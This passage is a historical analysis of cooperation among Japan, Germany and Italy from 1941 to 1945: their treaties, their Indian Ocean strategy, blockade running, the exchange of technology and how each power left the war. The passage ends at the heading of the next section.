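Japan was more successful in keeping its own peace with the Soviet Union, but it had to give up its oil and coal concessions in northern Sakhalin, which it did in an agreement signed in Moscow in March 1944. Matsuoka had promised in 1941 to work for this, and his successors had delayed it for three years. The army recorded the decision with relief in its war diary. It did not know that five months earlier Stalin had told Hull, the American secretary of state, that he would join the war against Japan once Germany was beaten.

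### The Soviet attack of August 1945

Japan also weakened its defences against the Soviet Union. By the summer of 1944 it had withdrawn ten of the seventeen divisions in Manchuria to fight the Americans in the Pacific, and in September the high command ordered the Kwantung Army there to give up plans for an offensive. As the army weakened, the Japanese government depended more on Soviet goodwill, and Shoji thinks this dependence encouraged wishful thinking about Stalin.

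At the Yalta conference in February 1945, Stalin promised the Americans and British that he would enter the war against Japan two to three months after Germany's surrender. On 5 April Molotov told Sato that the Soviet Union was denouncing the neutrality pact. He complained in a statement, which ibiblio reproduces, that Japan had been helping Germany and was fighting the Soviet Union's allies. But he invoked Article 3, which allowed either party to prevent renewal by giving a year's notice, so the pact remained in force until April 1946.

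Japanese leaders took some comfort from this. Torashiro Kawabe, the deputy chief of the army general staff, wrote in his diary that he could not believe Stalin would open a new front in East Asia, but he wondered in the same entry whether this was "wishful thinking". Reports of Soviet troops moving east had been arriving since February.

In May the six most senior members of the government and high command decided to approach Moscow. They wanted to keep the Soviet Union out of the war, win its favourable neutrality and eventually have it mediate with the United States and Britain. They were willing to return southern Sakhalin and, if necessary, the northern Kuril Islands, though at Yalta the Americans and British had already promised Stalin all the Kurils. The decision also ended unofficial peace contacts through the Vatican, Sweden and Switzerland. Togo, foreign minister again, thought it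 was too late to win over the Soviet government with concessions. He went along partly because the army, which refused to deal directly with the Americans, would accept Soviet mediation.

In June 1945 Koki Hirota, a former prime minister, met the Soviet ambassador and offered a long-term alliance against Britain and the United States, but made no progress. In July the Japanese government asked to send Konoe to Moscow, and the Soviet government replied that the purpose of the visit was unclear. When the Allies called on Japan to surrender on 26 July, Japan delayed its answer, hoping to hear from Stalin.

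On 8 August Molotov read Sato a declaration of war. Soviet troops crossed into Manchuria just after midnight, according to the encyclopaedia article *Soviet–Japanese Neutrality Pact*. In the declaration, the Soviet government justified the attack as a duty to its allies and did not mention the neutrality pact, which still had eight months to run. The general staff in Tokyo had expected no attack before the end of August, and the Kwantung Army none before the following spring. In a plan drafted on 9 August, with Soviet forces already advancing through Manchuria, Japanese army staff proposed not to declare war on the Soviet Union, so that Moscow could still help negotiate a peace.

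## Pearl Harbor, the 1942 military agreement and the Indian Ocean

In November 1941 Japan was close to war with the United States, and its leaders wanted Germany to join them. The Tripartite Pact did not oblige Germany to do so if Japan struck first. By mid-January 1942 Germany had declared war on the United States, and Japan had a treaty against a separate peace and a military agreement with both European allies. But Japan had attacked without telling them where or when, and in 1942 the three powers made little use of the Indian Ocean, where their forces could have met.

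### What Germany and Italy knew before the attack

The Japanese army made the first approach when General Okamoto, who dealt with foreign armies on the general staff, suggested a joint peace to Ott, the German ambassador. Ribbentrop replied on 21 November that if Germany or Japan went to war with the United States, "no matter for what reason", it was natural that they should make peace only together. Okamoto welcomed this and asked whether Germany would consider itself at war if Japan attacked first. A prosecution brief in the University of Virginia Law Library's *Collaboration between Japan, Germany and Italy Vol. VII* describes the exchange.

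According to a telegram in the University of Virginia Law Library volume, Ott advised Okamoto that Japan could hesitate at first and leave the Americans to decide on war, which would be hard for them to do at home. That would have suited Germany, which wanted Japan to fight the British and preferred the Americans to stay out. It suited Japan less, because the American bases in the Philippines lay beside the sea route to the oilfields of Southeast Asia.

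On the evening of 28 November Ribbentrop answered Okamoto's question in a conversation with Oshima, the Japanese ambassador in Berlin. Ribbentrop said that if Japan went to war with the United States, Germany "of course, would join the war immediately". Oshima had told him earlier in the conversation that he knew of no definite Japanese plans, although the Japanese carriers had sailed for Hawaii two days before. Oshima's report survives because American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic telegrams, and ibiblio (1941) reproduces their translation.

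Two days later, Tokyo told Oshima to warn Hitler and Ribbentrop "very secretly" that war with Britain and the United States might break out "quicker than anyone dreams". The telegram, also on ibiblio, blamed British and American troop movements and predicted a sudden clash of arms. The two surviving parts give no place or date. The missing part can hardly have named Pearl Harbor, given how the Germans reacted a week later. The Americans translated the message on 1 December, so they had much the same warning as Hitler.

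On 3 December the Japanese ambassador in Rome asked Mussolini whether Italy would declare war at once if Japan did. Mussolini said the Tripartite Pact obliged Italy to do so, according to the ambassador's report, hosted on ibiblio. He was wrong, because the pact applied only when an ally was attacked, and Oshima conceded after the war that no clause justified the request. Mussolini also promised to keep the British navy busy in the Mediterranean, which Italy was already trying to do.

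The German government took two days to reply to the Japanese. Ciano (1941) wrote in *Entries in Diary of Count Galeazzo Ciano* on 4 December that the idea of provoking the Americans pleased the Germans "less and less". He may have mistaken delay for reluctance, because Hitler was away at the southern front in Russia, where his troops were retreating. At three in the morning on 5 December, Ribbentrop sent the German ambassador in Rome to Ciano's house with a draft treaty.

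Ribbentrop also wanted Japan to guarantee it would stop American supplies from reaching the Soviet Union through Vladivostok. On 6 December Tokyo instructed Oshima to talk him out of it. Oshima could say that Japan would capture American ships on this route, but that it could not seize Soviet ones while it needed to keep the Soviet Union out of the war. If the Germans made the guarantee an absolute condition, Japan would have "no way but to postpone" the treaty, according to the telegram on ibiblio. Although Japan was about to attack the world's strongest industrial power, it would rather go without a signed German promise than risk war with the Soviet Union. It could be firm because Ribbentrop had already told Oshima that Germany would fight.

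By then Ott had learned from a source in the Japanese Foreign Ministry that officials were discussing how to start the war with the United States, including whether to declare it as the fighting began or afterwards. His telegram, in the University of Virginia Law Library volume, reached Berlin on 6 December. The Germans therefore knew that war was very near, but not that it would begin the next day with an attack on the American fleet in Hawaii. Dülffer finds that Pearl Harbor surprised both Germany and Italy. Ribbentrop was overjoyed when he telephoned Ciano that night.

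Japan had good reason to keep the target secret, since the attack depended on surprise. If the government had sent the plan to Oshima in the code it was using, the Americans would probably have read it, though the Japanese did not know this. The Germans could not fairly object to the secrecy, because they had hidden Barbarossa from the Japanese in the spring.

Germany and Italy declared war on the United States on 11 December. According to a Japanese telegram on ibiblio, Hitler had ordered his navy on the morning of 8 December to attack American ships. Dülffer thinks Hitler had two main reasons for going to war with the United States: the Americans were already helping to hunt German submarines in the Atlantic, and Japan might easily lose if it fought them alone, whereas a war in two oceans would divide American forces.

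### The agreement against a separate peace

The three governments signed their new treaty in Berlin on the same day. Its four articles appear in the New York Times' *Germany, Italy, and Japan Sign New Pact Barring a Separate Peace* (1941). Article I committed the signatories to wage war on the United States and Britain "in common and jointly" until the end of hostilities. Under Article II, none of them could make an armistice or peace with either enemy unless all three agreed. In Article III they promised to collaborate closely after victory to establish a new order, and Article IV tied the treaty's duration to that of the Tripartite Pact.

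The treaty closed a gap in the Tripartite Pact, which did not cover a separate peace. Matsuoka had told the Privy Council in September 1940 that if war came, the allies would negotiate a promise not to make one. Aizawa, in a reply that Kagatani summarises, takes the need for another treaty as proof that the first was weak. That seems right, although the new promise was also useful to Japan, whose war plan relied on Germany defeating Britain. Japan would have been in serious trouble if Hitler had settled with the British instead.

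The ban on a separate peace did not cover the Soviet Union. Japan wanted to stay neutral in the German-Soviet war and some of its leaders hoped to end it, while Hitler would not have wanted a Japanese veto over his dealings with Stalin. The agreement also contained no guarantee about Vladivostok, so Ribbentrop had evidently given way. According to the University of Virginia Law Library volume, when Hitler raised the subject with Oshima on 14 December, Oshima told him that stopping American shipments would be easy because the ships had to pass through straits within artillery range. His answer looks evasive, since his government had told him eight days earlier that it could not interfere with Soviet ships.

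In *Mussolini's War Statement* (1941), Mussolini announced that the Tripartite Pact had become a military alliance. His generals were more cautious. Mario Roatta, the army's chief of staff, hoped for some relief in the Mediterranean if Britain and the United States suffered losses elsewhere. Efisio Marras, the head of the Italian military mission in Berlin, pointed out that Germany now had to fight the Americans, which it had tried to avoid. According to Labanca, the Comando Supremo recorded in its war diary on 16 December that Japanese help could only "buy time" for the Italian forces in North Africa.

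### The military agreement of 18 January 1942

Japan presented a draft military agreement to the Germans on 15 December. Keitel for Germany, Marras for Italy, and the representatives of the army and navy staffs for Japan signed the final version in Berlin on 18 January. The full text, included in the University of Virginia Law Library volume, has three parts and is only a few pages long. According to its preamble, the agreement was meant to secure "operational cooperation" and destroy the enemy's fighting power as soon as possible.

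Part I of the agreement divided the world into two zones at about 70 degrees east, a line that runs through western Siberia, Afghanistan and the western edge of India. Japan's zone stretched east from the line to the west coast of America and included Australia and New Zealand. The German and Italian zone stretched west to America's east coast and included Africa, Europe and the Middle East. The last clause allowed operations in the Indian Ocean to cross the line "according to the situation".

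Part II assigned each side its tasks, which were largely mirror images of each other.

| Task | Japan | Germany and Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Bases to destroy | British, American and Dutch bases in Greater East Asia | British and American bases in the Near and Middle East, the Mediterranean and the Atlantic |
| Forces to destroy | British and American forces in the Pacific and Indian Ocean | British and American forces in the Atlantic and Mediterranean |
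| If the enemy fleets gathered in the other ocean | Step up attacks on shipping in the Pacific and Indian Ocean, and send some warships to the Atlantic | Send some warships to the Pacific |

The three powers were already carrying out most of these tasks or intended to do so anyway. The exception was the promise to send warships to the other ocean, which was not very realistic. Italy could barely find the fuel to escort convoys to Libya, and a Japanese squadron in the Atlantic would have had no secure supply route home. Labanca calls the idea of European ships in the Pacific improbable and suspects that the Japanese wanted it so that the alliance would look balanced.

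In Part III of the agreement, the three powers undertook to maintain contact about "important points of operational planning", exchange information, and cooperate in economic and psychological warfare. They would also set up military communications, sea transport across the Indian Ocean and, if technically possible, an air link. The most specific clause, in the University of Virginia Law Library text, concerned attacks on merchant shipping. A power planning economic warfare outside its own zone had to inform the others beforehand, so that they could arrange bases, supplies and repairs.

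Dividing the world into zones was reasonable, as the allies were thousands of miles apart and each knew its own region best. But the agreement set no priority among the zones. Tomoyuki Wada, a Japanese officer and military historian whose comments Kagatani also summarises, contrasts it with the Anglo-American conference of the same weeks, which confirmed that Europe came first. Britain was the obvious first target for the Axis, because all three powers were fighting it and it had forces in all their theatres. Hitler's Directive No. 24 had named Britain as the common enemy to defeat quickly, but the January agreement always listed Britain and the United States together, without ranking them.

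The 1942 military agreement did not mention the Soviet Union, where most of the German army was fighting and badly needed help that winter. It required nothing of Japan's large army in Manchuria. The limited common plan left out both Germany's biggest campaign and Japan's long war in China.

The agreement also did not name any operation for the allies to carry out together, or create a staff to plan one. The commissions in Berlin already existed, but any of the three powers could block their decisions. Labanca finds the text too general for a military document and closer to a diplomatic one. The Comando Supremo recorded the agreement without enthusiasm in its war diary. The diary reports that on 17 January, the day before the signing, Admiral Riccardi, the head of the Italian navy, told Cavallero, the chief of the general staff, "Japan will take care of itself."

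### The argument over the line through Asia

Several German offices objected to the Japanese draft, which had proposed the 70-degree line from the start. Diplomats feared that a military boundary would become a political one after the war. The army was disappointed that the draft contained no promise to attack the Soviet Union or stop the shipments to Vladivostok. The armed forces' economic office complained that the line cut through regions whose industries and raw materials depended on each other.

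The economic office proposed a different boundary. It would follow the eastern border of Iran, the northern border of Afghanistan and the western border of China, then run north along the Yenisei River to the Arctic. Japan would get all of Afghanistan and British India, while Germany would get more of Siberia, including the coal and steel of the Kuznetsk basin. The division made economic sense, but Germany was far from controlling Kuznetsk, since its army was then retreating from Moscow, about 3,000 kilometres away.

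Hitler accepted the Japanese line without changes, possibly because he did not expect to take much territory beyond the Urals. Dülffer notes that the powers never agreed whether the line applied inside the Soviet Union, with which Japan was at peace. The clause therefore gave Japan responsibility for most of Siberia without obliging it to fight there.

India also caused diplomatic disputes between Japan and its two allies, Labanca reports. Most of it lay in the Japanese zone, with only a strip around Karachi on the German and Italian side. Germany and Italy had their own plans for stirring up revolt in India, and a strict division would have left Japan to decide the country's future. But neither Germany nor Italy had troops nearby, whereas the Japanese army was entering Burma in the same month.

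### The Indian Ocean in the spring of 1942

The British sent most of the supplies for their army in Egypt around the Cape of Good Hope and up through the Indian Ocean, because the Mediterranean was too dangerous for regular convoys. Oil from Iran crossed the same waters, as did American aid that reached the Soviet Union through the Persian Gulf. An attack on these routes would have helped Rommel in Africa and the German army in Russia. It would also have weakened the British in India, which mattered to Japan.

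On 13 February 1942, two days before Singapore fell, Admiral Raeder told Hitler that Suez and Basra were the western pillars of the British position in the Indian Ocean, and that an early attack on Suez was very important. On 27 March Kurt Fricke, his chief of staff for operations, urged Naokuni Nomura, the Japanese naval representative in Berlin, to press for Japanese attacks on Indian Ocean shipping routes. Fricke thought Japan should give Ceylon, the Seychelles and Madagascar priority over Australia. Nomura had signed the January agreement for the Japanese navy but could not change Japan's plans, and Fricke could not order Rommel to advance.

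Some Japanese naval officers wanted much the same thing. The staff of the Combined Fleet, Japan's main battle force, had considered invading Ceylon, but the army refused to provide the troops. The navy decided on a raid instead, which took place in April 1942. The carriers went no further than the waters around Ceylon, about 2,000 nautical miles short of Aden. Dülffer is wrong to date the fleet's one westward voyage to February and to say that it reached the western shores of the ocean. In February the carriers were bombing Darwin in northern Australia.

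The raid was a considerable success. Aircraft from five carriers attacked Colombo on 5 April and Trincomalee on 9 April and sank a small British carrier and two heavy cruisers. A second Japanese force sank more than twenty merchant ships in the Bay of Bengal. The British sent their slower battleships to East Africa and were too weak to contest control of the eastern half of the ocean. The Japanese carriers then sailed home to prepare for operations in the Pacific.

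On 8 April, between the two attacks, the Japanese told Fricke that they would send four or five submarines and two armed merchant ships to the waters between Aden and the Cape, but they would not tell him their plans for Ceylon or Madagascar. The Germans had no comparable move ready. Rommel was still in Libya, west of Tobruk, and did not begin his offensive until 26 May. By the time he reached El Alamein at the start of July, Japan had lost four of its best carriers at Midway.

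### Madagascar

Madagascar belonged to Vichy France, which was cooperating with Germany. The island lies beside the route from the Cape to Suez and was well inside the German and Italian zone. According to Dülffer, the French were prepared to offer Japan bases there, and the Germans reluctantly agreed, though they regarded a Japanese base as an intrusion. The Comando Supremo's diary also mentions the question in March. The January agreement allowed Japanese operations across the line in the Indian Ocean but did not settle who could keep a base on the other side.

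The British acted before the Axis powers had settled the matter. They feared that the Japanese would use Diego Suarez, the main harbour, so they landed there on 5 May and captured it within about two days. The Japanese submarines arrived at the end of the month and launched midget submarines, which damaged the battleship *Ramillies* and sank a tanker in the harbour. The larger submarines then moved into the channel between Madagascar and Africa, where they sank more than twenty merchant ships in June and July.

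Wada argues that the three powers never made a coordinated effort in the Indian Ocean. That is slightly too harsh, because Germany had asked for this Japanese submarine campaign and Japan had told the Germans about it in advance, much as the January 1942 agreement required. But the campaign was very small, and the Japanese navy sent its submarines elsewhere after a few weeks. Germany began a regular submarine campaign there only in 1943, with the help of a base at Penang in Malaya.

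### Whether the two wars could have met

Raeder's proposal had some practical basis. If Japan had kept even part of its carrier force in the western Indian Ocean from April to July, it could have done great damage to British supplies just as Rommel attacked, without landing an army in Arabia or meeting the Germans at Suez. A handful of submarines had sunk more than twenty ships without carrier support. After Tobruk fell in June, the United States sent some 300 Sherman tanks to Egypt by the Cape route, and these helped the British to win at El Alamein in the autumn. Churchill had warned Roosevelt in April that Japanese control of the western Indian Ocean could bring down Britain's whole position in the Middle East.

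But Japan's means were limited. Colombo is about 3,400 nautical miles from Suez, and the carriers depended on a small number of fast tankers for refueling. Japan had started the war with roughly six million tons of merchant shipping, and its planners thought the civilian economy needed about half of it. Japan had used much of the rest to conquer Southeast Asia and now needed those ships to bring home oil and other raw materials. Most of the army was in China and Manchuria. Holding Ceylon would have required a garrison and steady supplies across an ocean where the British still had submarines.

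The American fleet was an even better reason to stay out of the Indian Ocean. Its carriers had escaped the attack on Pearl Harbor, and on 18 April they launched bombers against Tokyo. Sending Japan's best ships to Aden would have left the home islands exposed for weeks. Yamamoto's aim of destroying the American carriers before the United States could build more was reasonable, even though it led to disaster at Midway.

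A meeting of German and Japanese forces was therefore very unlikely in 1942. It would have required Rommel to take Egypt with a supply line that could barely keep him at El Alamein, or the German army to cross the Caucasus and continue into Iran. Japan could have waged a longer campaign against shipping, which would probably have made the British position in Egypt much more difficult. That campaign might also have failed, since convoys could have waited in South African ports until the carriers had to leave. But the Axis powers never weighed these risks together. Germany wanted Japan to concentrate on Britain, while Japan had to worry about the United States, and the January agreement allowed each to go on as before.

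Both sides were still considering the idea that summer. At the end of July a Japanese force of cruisers and destroyers gathered at Mergui, on the coast of Burma, to raid shipping in the Indian Ocean. On 3 August Cavallero told the Japanese military mission in Rome that cooperation would generally be indirect but could become direct in the Indian Ocean. He added that Mussolini saw the Middle East as "the true second front". Four days later the Americans landed on Guadalcanal in the South Pacific, and Japan cancelled the raid.

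### The declaration on India

The Axis powers also discussed a political appeal to the peoples between their two zones. Subhas Chandra Bose, an Indian nationalist leader who had escaped to Berlin in 1941, wanted them to declare their support for Indian independence. According to Dülffer, Germany and Japan prepared a declaration on a free India, and Germany invited Japan to help prepare another on a free Arabia, which it did. Military advances and uprisings were supposed to help each other. The governments issued neither declaration.

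A declaration promising India freedom would have required very little of the Axis powers. The British had offered India self-government after the war, but talks with Indian leaders broke down in April, and in August Britain arrested Gandhi and much of the nationalist leadership, setting off widespread unrest. Mussolini favoured a declaration. Hitler thought it premature while German troops were so far away. His objection had some merit, because a promise of freedom might have looked like ordinary propaganda when the governments making it could not reach India. Dülffer links the failure with the end of the German advance in North Africa that summer. He places the halt west of the Egyptian border, but Rommel had by then advanced deep into Egypt.

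Hitler's racial beliefs probably made him less willing to act. He admired British rule in India as the achievement of a "white" people. After Singapore fell, he remarked in private that he would rather have sent the British twenty divisions than see the Japanese rule there. In October he still regretted that Britain's behaviour had lost the white race such rich territories. These feelings did not stop him from making bargains with Japan, since he had accepted a line that put most of India in the Japanese zone, but they may have made him slower to help the Japanese take advantage of those bargains.

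Japan's army had reached the Indian border in 1942 but was committed elsewhere, and it did not mount a serious invasion until it attacked Imphal in the spring of 1944. By then Germany could no longer threaten the Middle East.

### Japan's silence about Midway

The Japanese navy lost four carriers at Midway in early June 1942. It publicly admitted losing one and said another was damaged. Dülffer finds that Japan did not inform the Germans directly of the defeat, even though the January agreement called for the allies to exchange information important to operations. The navy was also hiding its losses from the Japanese public and most of the government, so it was probably not singling out its allies.

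The Germans and Italians could still follow American announcements, but they had no reliable way to judge how much to believe. Their requests therefore took little account of Japan's losses. When Cavallero spoke hopefully in August of direct cooperation in the Indian Ocean, Japan had far fewer carriers to send there than he had reason to think.

Japan did not give a clearer account of its position until 5 December 1942, when its military mission in Rome delivered a document on the conduct of the war to the Comando Supremo. In the document, which Labanca quotes at length, the Japanese wrote that they had to deal with the Pacific and could not directly support Axis operations. They advised that Germany go on the defensive in Russia, and that Germany and Italy strengthen North Africa, take the Black Sea port of Batumi and advance into the Middle East. This advice might have been useful three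 months earlier, but by December Rommel was retreating across Libya and the Soviet army had surrounded a German army at Stalingrad. The Japanese also complained that they did not have "sufficient information regarding the progress of the war", and Cavallero replied by asking for rubber.

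## What the three powers exchanged, and how each left the war, 1941–1945

Cavallero's request for rubber was typical of what Germany and Italy wanted from Japan. Both were short of rubber, tin, tungsten and edible fats, and Japan had plenty of these after it conquered Southeast Asia. Japan needed machine tools, special steels, optical instruments and modern weapons, which Germany made. The allies could therefore trade usefully even without a common strategy, provided they could move the goods.

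### From the railway to the submarine

Until June 1941, goods could cross the Soviet Union on the Trans-Siberian Railway. According to Dülffer, Germany received rubber, fats, other food, chrome and manganese this way. Japan mainly wanted military products, which the Germans needed themselves. Germany closed the route by invading the Soviet Union. According to *Transportation Problems*, an unsigned article on the military history website Weapons and Warfare, the invasion also ended a plan for a large aircraft factory in Manchukuo, because its heavy equipment could only have come by rail. By December 1941, about 90,000 tons of German goods were waiting in East Asia.

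Italy had received very little. In 1940 Japan secretly supplied Italian East Africa, which the British had cut off, but the deliveries seem to have totalled only about 2,500 tons of aircraft fuel, 6,000 tyres and some food. Labanca thinks this was far too little to matter.

Blockade runners, merchant ships that tried to slip past Allied patrols, replaced the railway. Japan had no ships to spare, so nearly all of them were German, with a few Italian ones. They sailed mostly in winter, when long nights and bad weather made them harder to find. American intelligence officers counted the voyages in *Blockade-Running Between Europe and the Far East by Submarines, 1942-44* (1944):

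| Vessels and period | Left Asia for Europe | Arrived | Left Europe for Asia | Arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface ships, July 1941–March 1942 | 14 | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| Surface ships, winter 1942–43 | 11 | 4 | 17 | 10 |
| Surface ships, winter 1943–44 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Submarines, 1942 to November 1944 | 11 | 6 | 35 | 20 |

Three of the submarines were still at sea when the count ended. Weapons and Warfare gives slightly different figures for the surface ships, but the decline is just as steep. By its count, nine of eleven reached Europe in the first winter and four of sixteen in the second.

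From 1940 to 1944, surface ships left Asia with more than 200,000 tons of cargo for Germany, and over half of it arrived. This included 44,000 tons of rubber, more than 50,000 tons of edible oils and fats, and over 6,000 tons of metals and ores. Most of the rubber came early. Another Weapons and Warfare article puts the rubber landed in France between January 1941 and March 1942 at 32,650 tons. In July 1942 Japan offered Germany 60,000 tons of rubber from that year's harvest, more than Germany received by sea in the whole war. Less cargo went the other way, about 57,000 tons in the two winters from 1941 to 1943, according to Weapons and Warfare.

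The losses rose in the second winter partly because the Allies now held North Africa and could patrol the approaches to France more easily. The Allies had also begun to read German naval signals quickly. To keep its submarines from sinking the blockade runners, the German command radioed them when to leave single ships alone in a strip of the Atlantic 200 miles wide. *Surface Blockade Runners*, a chapter of a US Navy history of signals intelligence, describes how the Allies learned from these orders where to look. In February 1943 one message gave the name, disguise, call sign and guns of the *Hohenfriedburg*, and a British cruiser sank her within days of the Allies reading it.

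Radio silence was dangerous too. The *Doggerbank* travelled faster than the German command expected and did not report her position. In early March 1943 she reached an area where the ban on attacks had lapsed, and a German submarine probably sank her by mistake.

The *Osorno* was the last ship to get through. It reached the Gironde in western France on 25 December 1943 and had to be beached. Dülffer dates the last arrival to November and says that its rubber supplied German war industry for another year. The rubber could have lasted that long because German factories made synthetic rubber and needed natural rubber mainly to mix with it. In January 1944 the Germans cancelled the remaining sailings.

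Hitler had ordered twenty cargo submarines a year earlier to bring 20,000 tons a year from Asia, but German shipyards finished none of them. The navy used converted Italian submarines and ordinary U-boats instead. The American officers estimated that the 26 successful submarine voyages together had carried less than one surface ship could. Dülffer thinks that Asian raw materials, increasingly shipped by submarine, were crucial to Germany in the last two years of the war. That is doubtful for the submarine cargoes, because only about 1,000 tons can have reached Europe that way. A little tungsten was useful for cutting tools, but Germany needed much more.

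### The agreement of January 1943

Germany and Japan signed an economic agreement on 20 January 1943, and Italy signed one with Japan the same day. The talks had begun early in 1942, when both sides still expected to control the seas. The Germans found it hard to accept that raw materials from the French and Dutch colonies now belonged to Japan's economic sphere. Oshima suggested a German loan of one billion yen.

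The Japanese also asked for a million tons of steel and 500,000 tons of shipping with German crews. The Germans replied that they could not ship so much steel and barely had enough vessels to supply their army in Africa. They had already sold four of their twelve ships in East Asia to Japan and chartered seven others to it. In September 1942 the German commercial attaché in Tokyo protested that Japan was slow to conclude a rubber agreement, would not let Germans watch the loading at Singapore, and was offering copra when German tankers had come for coconut oil.

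These were fairly ordinary commercial disputes, and the two governments might have settled them sooner if they had treated the trade as urgent. But they were also bargaining over who would profit from Asia after the war. By the time they agreed, the Allies were sinking most of the ships that would have carried the goods.

### Why the blueprints came so late

Licences and designs were much easier to move than steel. A secret annex to the Tripartite Pact had promised Japan technical help, and in December 1940 the Japanese army and navy sent missions to Germany to obtain it. Hitler was generous, as Directive No. 24 showed, because he hoped German weapons would encourage Japan to attack Singapore.

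German officials were less willing. The navy wanted to supply only what would help Japan fight Britain and the United States soon. Companies feared that the Japanese would pass manufacturing secrets to the Americans or become competitors after the war. The foreign ministry, which wanted to use the Japanese requests as leverage in trade talks, insisted on a single list and then spent months consulting other ministries about it. Officials agreed on a shorter version in September 1941 but did not show it to Japan until February 1942. It had 62 items, and in July the Japanese asked for 216.

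The Japanese hoped to buy single samples and copy them, while the German high command and industry wanted them to buy expensive licences as well. The Japanese appealed to Hitler, who let them have the samples without the licences. They still had to arrange payment and delivery with each manufacturer.

In May 1944 Hitler ordered his officials to give Japan patents and blueprints for all industrial products, with no payment during the war. Transport was probably one reason, since Oshima had told Tokyo when the surface sailings ended the previous winter that submarines could not carry heavy cargo and that only an exchange of patent rights remained. Germany's worsening position must also have made postwar competition seem less important. The Germans could have sent many of the same drawings in 1941 or 1942, when most ships still got through and Japanese factories would have had years to use them.

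Much of what Germany sent was lost at sea. According to *Blockade-Running Between Europe and the Far East by Submarines, 1942-44*, by November 1944 submarines had loaded eight sets of one type of German ground radar for Japan, and at least four of the sets had sunk. At least 20 of 26 cipher machines and about 95 of 106 tons of mercury had also sunk.

The Japanese submarine *I-29* reached Singapore from France in July 1944, but an American submarine sank it on the way to Japan. Some of its passengers had flown ahead, one of them carrying part of the plans for Germany's new jet and rocket aircraft. Japanese engineers used these and their own work to build a jet, the Kikka, which first flew on 7 August 1945, eight days before Japan announced its surrender.

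Hitler also gave Japan two complete U-boats, hoping that its navy would copy them and sink more merchant ships. One arrived in 1943, but the Japanese found it too complicated to mass-produce. The Allies sank the other in 1944 with a Japanese crew on board.

### The German submarines at Penang

German and Japanese sailors worked side by side at Penang, in Malaya, where the Japanese navy let the Germans use the port from the summer of 1943. About ten U-boats set out from Europe to begin a campaign in the Indian Ocean, but the Allies sank most of them on the way and only four arrived, in October and November. By then these four had sunk about half a dozen merchant ships there. *U-188* alone sank seven more on its way home in early 1944. American intelligence believed that at least ten German submarines were east of Cape Town that November.

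The Germans depended on Japan for fuel, food and dock space. Japanese yards were short of workers, so tired German crews did many of their own repairs. The crews also needed German torpedoes, which had to come from Europe. The two navies forbade attacks on submarines in the area to avoid sinking each other's boats. Otherwise each navy mostly ran its own campaign, and there was no joint command.

The Japanese also had few escorts to protect the sea around Penang, and the Allies sank at least three cargo-carrying submarines near the port between November 1943 and September 1944. The Allies sank two of the three surface ships that the Germans had used to refuel U-boats in the Indian Ocean.

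Dülffer calls the campaign "rudimentary", which seems fair. Still, the Axis allies were sharing a base and supplies, which they had failed to do in 1942.

### Reading Oshima's telegrams

Germany and Japan were too far apart to consult without radio, and the Allies could read much of what they sent. American codebreakers had broken Japan's main diplomatic cipher, which they called Purple, in 1940. In the spring of 1941 the Germans learned that the Americans were probably reading Japanese telegrams and warned Oshima, Japan's ambassador in Berlin. The warning was one of the most useful pieces of information that either ally gave the other, but after Oshima passed it on, officials in Tokyo decided that the cipher was safe and went on using it.

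Hitler and Ribbentrop talked to Oshima often, and he reported the conversations in detail. In September 1944 George Marshall, the US army's chief of staff, described Oshima's telegrams as the Americans' main source on Hitler's intentions in Europe.

One of the best examples dates from just before the Normandy landings. On 27 May 1944 Hitler told Oshima that he expected the Allies to establish a bridgehead in Normandy or Brittany and then make their main attack across the Strait of Dover. The Allies had invented army units in south-east England to make the Germans expect this, and by early June they had Oshima's report and could see that Hitler believed it. They had other evidence that the deception was working, but very little of it came so directly from Hitler.

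Oshima's reports were not always right. After a visit to Bordeaux in October 1943, he told Tokyo that he had seen two ships loaded with steel, aluminium and formic acid. The American naval command in the Atlantic had this information on 14 November, four days after he sent it. But the captains had also told him, wrongly, that other ships had already left for Asia. His report in April that no surface ships would sail until November had been more useful, because it gave the Allies months to prepare.

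### Italy's armistice

By the summer of 1943 Italy needed far more help than Japan could give. On 25 June the Japanese general Moriakira Shimizu told Mussolini that Italy was wasting oil and held up Japan as an example, mentioning that his own daughter worked in a factory. Labanca also reports that Mussolini, in his last conversation with the Japanese ambassador on the morning of 25 July, said Japan's efforts in Asia would not produce results until the following spring, too late to help Italy. The king had Mussolini arrested later that day.

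Badoglio, the new prime minister, said publicly that Italy would keep fighting, but secretly approached the Allies. His government signed an armistice on 3 September without asking Germany or Japan, although the December 1941 agreement required their consent. On 8 September, the day the Allies announced the armistice, the king was still assuring the German envoy that Italy would fight on.

Badoglio had a strong reason for the secrecy, since Hitler would certainly have refused a request for consent and occupied Italy at once. As it was, German troops disarmed most of the Italian army within days, and Hitler put Mussolini at the head of a new state in the north.

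On 9 September Japanese troops attacked the Italian posts in China. About a hundred Italians held the legation in Beijing for roughly a day, and the garrison of several hundred in Tianjin surrendered on 10 September. Italian crews at Shanghai scuttled their ships. The Japanese interned Italians who would not support Mussolini's new state, and handed Italian cargo submarines in Asian ports to the Germans.

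The promise therefore failed the first time a partner badly wanted to leave. Italy suffered German and Japanese reprisals for leaving, but the Germans would probably have occupied the country even without a treaty, because they did not want to give the Allies an easy route north.

### The end in Germany and Japan

In the last weeks of the war in Europe, leading Germans also tried to make a separate peace, without asking for Japan's consent. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, offered in April 1945 to surrender to Britain and the United States while continuing to fight the Soviet Union. After Hitler killed himself on 30 April, his successor, Dönitz, tried to surrender to the Western Allies first so that more Germans could escape the Soviet army. The Allies accepted some local surrenders but insisted that Germany surrender to all of them, which it did in early May.

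The agreement of 1941 had thus lasted between Germany and Japan for more than three years, but this is little evidence of its value. Hitler did not want to negotiate from weakness with Britain and the United States, both of which demanded unconditional surrender. Japanese planners evidently did not rely on the promise, since they were already worrying in 1943 that Germany would make peace in the West. The Japanese government protested at Germany's surrender and declared that its treaties with Germany had lapsed.

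Germany's surrender also ended the exchange of technology. *U-234* was carrying aircraft parts, technical drawings and uranium oxide to Japan when its captain decided to surrender to the Americans. Two Japanese officers on board killed themselves. One, Hideo Tomonaga, had gone to Europe by submarine in 1943 to study German submarine construction. The Japanese navy took control of six German submarines in Asian ports, including two that had once been Italian.

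Japan had no ally left to consult when it surrendered in August 1945, after two atomic bombs and the Soviet attack. Italy had declared war on Japan in July.

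## How Britain and the United States planned together, 1941–1945

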